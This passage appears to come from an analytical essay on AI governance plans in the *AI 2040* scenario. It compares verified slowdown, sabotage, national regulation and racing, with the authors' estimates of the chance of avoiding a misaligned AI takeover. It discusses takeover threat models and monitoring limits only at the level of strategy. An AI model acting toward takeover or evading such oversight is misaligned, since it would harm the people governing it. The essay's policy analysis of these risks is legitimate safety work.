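| The leader is barely ahead, or rivals can steal its models | Plan A or S; Plan B if rivals won't agree | A slowdown by the leader alone would be very short |
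| Rivals would race whatever anyone offers them | A national race or Plan B | Restraint wouldn't make them stop |
| Inspectors can't find cheating in time | Deterrence or C+ | An honest country can't rely on a deal |
| Inspections work but deals collapse after a few years | Limits on chip supply | Fewer chips make a restarted race slower |
| Automation of AI research is distant and progress stays gradual | Muddling through | People can correct mistakes as they appear |
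| Automation is near and progress becomes explosive | An early pause, then A or S | There is too little time to react later |
| Alignment is nearly solved | A national race or Plan C | Long delays add little safety |
| Alignment needs several more years | Plan A | Extra time can change the result |
| Alignment needs decades or is impossible | Plan S | Any superintelligence would be out of control |
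| A careful handoff is acceptable | Plan A; Plan C if a fast handoff is acceptable | The plan can end once the AI is trustworthy |
| Humans must keep control permanently | A lasting ceiling on capability and use | Stronger AI would gradually take over decisions |

A person who believes that China will race regardless and that alignment needs decades has no good option, since a race ends in disaster and a treaty is unavailable. The most useful thing they can do is try to make one of those assumptions false, for example by persuading Chinese leaders that alignment is that hard. Someone who thinks that takeoff will be gradual and alignment easy will find almost any plan tolerable, and can reasonably choose between plans on cost and convenience.

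### Changing plans midway

Governments will learn more about these assumptions as they go, so it matters which plans they can switch out of. Moving from cooperation to a moratorium is fairly easy. Under cooperation, inspectors are already at the data centres and the members already have a limit on capabilities, so they can stop raising it. They would still have to agree that the danger justified a moratorium, but they wouldn't have to invent a new system during an emergency.

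Going from a race to cooperation is much harder, partly because of the rival's distrust and partly because the racing country may have put its companies into a secret national project whose staff and political supporters expect to win. The Cold War shows that the change is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union built huge arsenals before they agreed to limit them. But they took more than twenty years to reach their first agreement on strategic weapons, and a fast AI takeoff might allow only months.

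A halt can turn into cooperation if its members restart together under common limits. Chips that accumulated during the halt would make the restart more dangerous, so the members would probably need to begin with a very low limit on research compute. Going from cooperation to a race is easy in practice, because each country keeps its companies and can ignore the agreement. The ease of leaving reassures a government that fears being trapped in a bad deal, but it also worries the other government.

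All this favours starting with cooperation when people are unsure, because it leaves most of the other plans open. But a badly enforced slowdown might restrain the most careful companies and leave reckless ones alone, which could be worse than not trying. Starting with cooperation also uses up time, so someone who expects takeoff within months may prefer an immediate pause.

The AI Futures Project's recommended sequence in December 2026 combines the two: pause, negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. Lifland would accept either Plan A or Plan S as the result of the talks. If the talks failed, the government would use "various strategies to slow down China". Lifland links these words to Plan B, which *AI 2040* defines by sabotage, though the phrase could also cover milder measures such as export controls.

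Negotiating before sabotage makes sense because sabotage would damage negotiations much more than negotiations would hinder later sabotage. But if China would need a year to catch up with American companies that had stopped, as the project estimated in August, a six-month pause would use about half of that time. The United States could then stretch a one-year takeoff to about 18 months, compared with 24 if it had never paused. The total delay is the same, but with the pause, part of it comes early, when AI is less dangerous and less able to help with safety research.

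In return, the pause might make a deal more likely. By Lifland's median estimates, takeoff lasts about four and a half years longer under Plan A than under Plan C+. If pausing first raised the chance of getting Plan A by ten percentage points, takeoff would last about five months longer on average, which is nearly as long as the pause. The pause therefore looks worthwhile if it makes China even modestly more likely to agree, but not if Chinese leaders would see it as a sign of weakness.

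China would also have a reason to prolong the talks, since its companies would be catching up. The United States would need a deadline, or at least an agreed description of failure, such as China refusing to declare its largest data centres by a certain date. Without one, American officials who wanted to race could call the talks a failure after a month, and those who wanted a deal could keep hoping until the American lead was gone. Announcing the deadline would put pressure on China, but China would then know how long it could stall.

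Other conditional plans have clearer triggers. Christiano's pause would last until companies could protect their models and research secrets, and outsiders could test that protection by attacking it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on a series of limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Kaplan welcomes the search for shared measures but sees several drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing the limit.

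The AI Futures Project recommends testing policies through "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds and seeing where it becomes hard to believe. For its own December sequence, the hardest part to write plausibly would probably be the period between the pause and the deal. An American president would have to hold back the country's most valuable companies for months while Chinese companies caught up, with no guarantee that the talks would produce anything.

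## The probabilities attached to the plans

The most complete set of odds for these plans is in Lifland's supplement to *AI 2040*. The table gives the figures as of 29 October 2026, when Hamamoto last checked them.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
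| B: sabotage | About 2 years (cyber) or 3 years (physical) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: national regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burning the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S has no row, and the authors count its odds of happening under "Other".

Like the takeoff lengths, the outcome chances are Lifland's own medians for attempts that begin in early 2029. They cover the various ways an attempt might go, so the 72% for Plan A includes clumsy attempts as well as good ones. The last column shows the range of answers from five authors: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and Greenblatt. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

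Avoiding a takeover doesn't guarantee a great future. Under Plan A, the probability of a great future is 30 points lower than the probability of avoiding a takeover. The difference covers futures where people keep control of AI but something else goes badly, such as a dictatorship or a war. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, then the chance of a great future once a takeover is avoided is 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. Overall, a great future is 32 points more likely under Plan A than under Plan D. Roughly 19 of those points come from a lower chance of takeover, and the other 13 from better results when there is no takeover.

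People may also disagree about what counts as a great future. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 ways humans and AI might coexist, and in most of them humans surrender control. Plan A ends in a handoff to AI, so someone who thinks no future run by AI can be great would put Plan A's chance of a great future far below 42%.

### Where the authors disagree

The authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover run from 70% to 81% under Plan A. Under Plan D, on somewhat looser assumptions, they run from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). The authors disagree mainly about how dangerous AI development would be without a treaty, and much less about how well a treaty would work.

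Their estimates differ slightly more for Plan C than for Plan D. In the Plan C chapter, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. All six had worked on the same scenario for about a year. Lifland's figure in the supplement implies a 60% chance, ten points higher than in the chapter. He may have had slightly different versions of the plan in mind, but ten points is also about as precise as anyone should expect estimates like these to be.

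In 2025, Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In the 2026 supplement, every estimate for Plan A is at least 19%. Definitions explain at least part of the difference, since the 2025 Plan A assumed strong political will and the 2026 estimates include weak attempts. Different authors' estimates for Plan C alone span 50 points, compared with 68 points between Greenblatt's best and worst plans, so a reader's view of the danger could depend almost as much on which author they trust as on which plan governments choose.

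Kokotajlo gives a lower figure for Plan A in one interview, which Rodriguez and Cox report as a roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe". He may be excluding takeovers that fall short of total catastrophe, or assuming that the plan is implemented well. Elsewhere in the interview, he says people would probably solve alignment if they did Plan A "really well".

### The odds of adoption

All five authors who gave odds think the most likely course is Plan D, in which the United States races at nearly full speed. Larsen puts it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean each at 30%, Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. All but Larsen therefore think the United States will probably do something else, though they don't agree on what.

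The supplement's range for Plan A was 3–15% in October, while Rodriguez and Cox, whose interview took place on 27 and 28 July, give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The wording probably accounts for much of the difference, because a looser deal is easier to reach than the one Lifland defines. News may also account for some of it. The introduction to a Lawfare podcast that Kokotajlo recorded on 3 August says he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. He called the public letter from AI company employees "really encouraging", so the change was presumably upwards. Edits to the supplements also continued until at least late September. Anyone who quotes either range should give its date and say which kind of deal it covers.

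The midpoints of the adoption ranges add up to 89.5%, which leaves about 10% for everything else. Combining those midpoints with Lifland's outcome estimates gives about a 39% chance of avoiding a takeover if one of the five plans happens. Plan D accounts for about 27% of the cases in which people avoid a takeover and Plan A for only 18%, because Plan D is much more likely to happen. This shows why someone who thinks a race is a terrible idea might still spend a career making one safer. These rough figures mix several people's views and shouldn't be quoted as anyone's forecast.

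### Changing the plan or making the race safer

Suppose a campaign moves ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. By Lifland's estimates, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover rises by

0.10 × (0.72 − 0.25) = 0.047

or 4.7 points. The chance of a great future rises by 0.10 × (0.42 − 0.10), or 3.2 points.

Safety researchers could gain the same 4.7 points by making Plan D less dangerous. Lifland gives Plan D a 25% chance of happening, so they would have to raise the chance of avoiding a takeover under it by about 19 points, from 25% to 44%. The result varies greatly by author. The table repeats the calculation for Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, using the authors' 70–81% range for Plan A.

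| Whose estimates | Gain from moving 10 points from D to A | Odds of Plan D | Safety improvement under D with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 4.7 points | 25% | 19 points |
| Kokotajlo | 6.0–7.1 points | 30% | 20–24 points |
| Greenblatt | 1.5–2.6 points | 28% | 5–9 points |

By Kokotajlo's figures, researchers would have to at least triple Plan D's 10% chance of going well, which looks very hard in a one-year takeoff. By Greenblatt's figures, raising the chance from 55% to about 62% would be enough, and a good safety team might manage that. This fits Greenblatt's advice in 2025 to put most effort into the plans that assume little political will.

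A ten-point shift would also be hard for a campaign to achieve, since it would nearly double the most optimistic author's odds for Plan A and more than quadruple the most pessimistic author's. By Lifland's estimates, moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A is worth about as much as making Plan D two points safer. With Larsen's 50% odds for Plan D, moving one point is worth nearly the same as making Plan D one point safer. Which to work on then depends on what a particular person can change. An engineer inside an AI company may be able to make Plan D safer but have almost no influence on a treaty, while a diplomat may be in the opposite position.

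Moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan C+ raises overall safety by two points, less than half as much as moving them to Plan A, but it requires only one government. Some work helps regardless of what governments do. For example, an alignment method that made every plan five points safer would raise overall safety by five points, slightly more than the ten-point shift to Plan A.

The same arithmetic applies to Alexander's argument against what he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies which care about alignment should stop work, and their employees should quit, even if everyone else keeps racing. Alexander objects that this gives up the chance of a good Plan C for a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A. Suppose a careful company at the front shuts down, which moves ten points of probability from Plan C to Plan D. The loss is 0.10 × (0.40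 − 0.25), or 1.5 points. To make up for it, the protest would have to move a little over three points from Plan D to Plan A. This is possible, since one dramatic resignation or closure might change a president's mind, but it would be a very large effect for one company when the authors put Plan A's total odds at 3–15%.

All these calculations assume that a government only just persuaded to choose Plan A by a campaign would carry it out as well as the average government that chooses it. It would probably do less well than one that wanted the plan all along. If such a reluctant Plan A had a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover, the ten-point shift would be worth 3 points, not 4.7. Greenblatt is fairly relaxed about this. In a comment that Zvi reproduces, he says that Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, and that verification and strong transparency are enough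 "to go pretty far".

### How the team's earlier forecasts did

The best evidence of these forecasters' accuracy is *AI 2027*, which most of them helped write. In February 2026, the team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A provisional analysis with data up to July 2026 raised that estimate to about 75%, and a separate update in August put it at 70–90%.

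Individual results varied widely around the average. The team expected the best AI system to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. Progress on METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete was 1.04 times the forecast rate. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the team expected.

When the scenario was published, its superhuman coder was 23 months away, in March 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the milestone would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in late 2027. An error of a year or less would be very good for a forecast that many readers thought absurd when it came out. Greenblatt, who didn't work on that scenario, came second out of 413 entries in a contest on AI forecasts for 2025.

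That record is about the speed of AI progress, so it is very little evidence of whether the team can predict treaties, sabotage or the behaviour of superintelligence. The forecasts in the table are also much harder to grade. The United States will follow only one course, so nobody will find out what would have happened under the other four. Even that course will produce only one result, so a takeover under Plan A wouldn't show that the 72% estimate was wrong.

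There is also no base rate for these estimates. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the nearest precedents for a deal are a few arms control agreements that limited much simpler things. The estimators are also few and think alike in important ways. They joined or worked with an organisation that exists because its members expect superintelligence soon and fear it, and they had been discussing the subject together for at least a year. Agreement among five such people that Plan D is most likely is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who formed their views independently.

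Outsiders tend to be less worried. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 published AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The respondents weren't trained forecasters, many had probably thought about the question only briefly, and AI has improved a lot since. But if the risk under Plan D were 5%, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by at most half a point, and the treaty's downsides would deserve much closer attention.

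The dates are a more immediate problem. Lifland's estimates assume that Washington attempts each plan from early 2029, but views at AI Futures Project have moved quickly, and it said in April that it planned to revise its timelines every quarter. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. By late November he thought it slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. On his latest dates, takeoff will probably have begun by early 2029, so inspectors would have far less time to set up and secret projects would have better AI to start from. On that view the 72% is too high for a Plan A that starts in 2029, and the case for starting one sooner is stronger.

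### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project bases its case less on the probabilities than on scenario scrutiny, which means writing out in detail how a policy would succeed. It thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test, because the writer finds that the plan is less likely to work than it seemed or has side effects that its supporters hadn't admitted. The team thinks few people try it because testing a favourite policy may reveal embarrassing problems, and testing an opponent's takes a lot of work and wins few arguments.

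It is hard to find a point in the events of *AI 2027* where making AI developers strictly liable for any harm their systems do would change the ending. Such a law might stop a few risky public releases early on, but it does nothing about a misaligned model that a company uses only internally, and after a takeover there would be no courts left to award damages. A supporter of liability can answer that the scenario is wrong and that criminals misusing AI are the more likely danger, in which case courts survive and companies have good reason to be careful. The two sides would then be arguing about which future to expect, which is better than arguing about whether liability is good in general.

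Kokotajlo would also apply the method to people without a plan. He told Lawfare that nobody can just say "Oh, we'll muddle through" without describing how, and that muddling through might look like *AI 2027*. He also said he may regret that almost nothing important happens in his own scenario until the deal with China. He would now start with domestic regulation. Writing out the scenario did help him see this problem, though apparently only after publication.

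A scenario can show that a plan doesn't work, but it is a poor guide to how likely a plan is to succeed. If a story needs ten independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the story has about an 11% chance. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says he first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He later decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was still the best available. Both views make sense. The plan could also succeed in ways that aren't in the published story, so its odds are higher than the story's. Nobody can work out how much higher by reading the story.

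In Hamamoto's summary, Séb Krier objects to the scenario format because a plan told this way has its assumptions fixed in place and seems to hang together better than it really does. He also thinks that expanding state power in the name of transparency is risky, and that Plan A pays too little attention to the politics of a deal with China, including Taiwan. The authors replied on 14 July that the plan spreads power and doesn't nationalise AI companies. They added that the government already has strong powers over those companies, through export controls and the Defense Production Act, and that transparency would let the public see how officials use those powers. They later softened the reply and withdrew two of its claims.

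The reply is stronger on state power than on the format. The government has those powers, as Anthropic discovered in June, and it is better for the public to be able to watch. But readers find detailed stories more convincing than they should, and publishing more detail doesn't fix that. Larsen's suggestion of a large set of competing scenarios is probably the best remedy, since a reader who has seen five coherent stories with different endings is less likely to believe any of them completely.

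### Selective optimism

The researcher Richard Ngo worked on *AI 2040* as a paid part-time consultant, and the team asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside it. His essay, "Selective Optimism", describes the scenario as an optimistic forecast, halfway between a prediction and a recommendation. He objects that readers can't tell which parts the team wants and which it included for realism. For example, humanity hands over to AI in 2040, two years after the chapter in which alignment becomes a science. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, because most people could not understand and consent to the change so quickly. Perhaps the team would too and thinks nothing slower is possible, but readers can't tell from the story.

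According to Zvi, the team would prefer a slower handoff, and Larsen has pointed readers to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. This answers the objection for people who read the supplement, but Ngo is more worried about those who don't. He advised the team to remove every date after the deal, arguing that many people will remember only that safety advocates recommended handing over power by 2040. Zvi disagrees and thinks critics would have mocked a scenario with no dates.

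Ngo's other objections are more relevant to the probabilities. He doubts that America and China will race as hard as the scenario assumes, because he expects AI to cause so much trouble inside each country that both governments become cautious. He also expects a slower takeoff. AI's test results would have astonished people twenty years ago, yet it has changed the world much less than they would have guessed, and he thinks forecasters should explain why that gap won't continue. His median forecast is that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today. If he is right, Plan D is less deadly than Lifland's 25% implies, and governments may slow down without the kind of deal that the authors think so unlikely.

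Larsen answers that people in Washington already talk about a race and a plan has to start from there. That is a good reason to mention the race, but a weaker reason to build the whole story around it. Kokotajlo strongly rejects the charge that the team accepted fast takeoff uncritically. He points to years of published predictions, some of which overestimated AI's effects, especially on persuasion, and some of which underestimated them. He also argues that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. The acceleration that researchers measured during the autumn supports this argument, but it doesn't show how quickly the rest of the economy will follow.

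### The dispute over 50% growth

The economic figures attracted the most ridicule. In the scenario, real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032, which would take nearly 14 years at the usual American rate of around 3% a year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote on 15 July that he seriously doubted there was a realistic scenario with such growth "that isn't really science fantasy". He noted that even 50% over five years, or about 8.4% a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country. He also questioned whether voters would accept an employment rate that falls to 12%.

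The growth comes from automation. In the scenario, AI and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. An ordinary economy can't quickly double its workforce, but factories can build more robots, and robots can build more factories. Governments in the scenario even limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute. Andy Masley, who reviewed an early draft and has no firm view on the economics of advanced AI, was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions once he accepted the assumptions.

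The authors say they are uncertain about the numbers, which come from their own economic model. They are confident only in the broad picture, in which AI transforms the economy and gives governments enormous sums to distribute. Some figures differ between sources. Hamamoto reports an employment rate of 17% in 2038, while Rodriguez and Cox say 8% of Americans still have jobs in 2036 and 2037. GDP figures are also hard to interpret in such an economy. Automated goods would become very cheap while land became more expensive, so a family could afford far more appliances but be no closer to buying a house in the city.

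How much this matters for Plan A depends on why someone doubts the growth. They might think that AI will become as capable as top experts, but that permits, mines and power lines will limit economic growth to 5% or 10% a year. In that case, the citizens' payments would be much smaller and the deal would be less attractive to voters, but the dangers of a race would be nearly the same. Zvi takes roughly this view, since he finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan holds up without them. Someone who doubts the growth because they don't expect AI to become that capable disagrees with the authors much more deeply, and should also doubt the 25% for Plan D.
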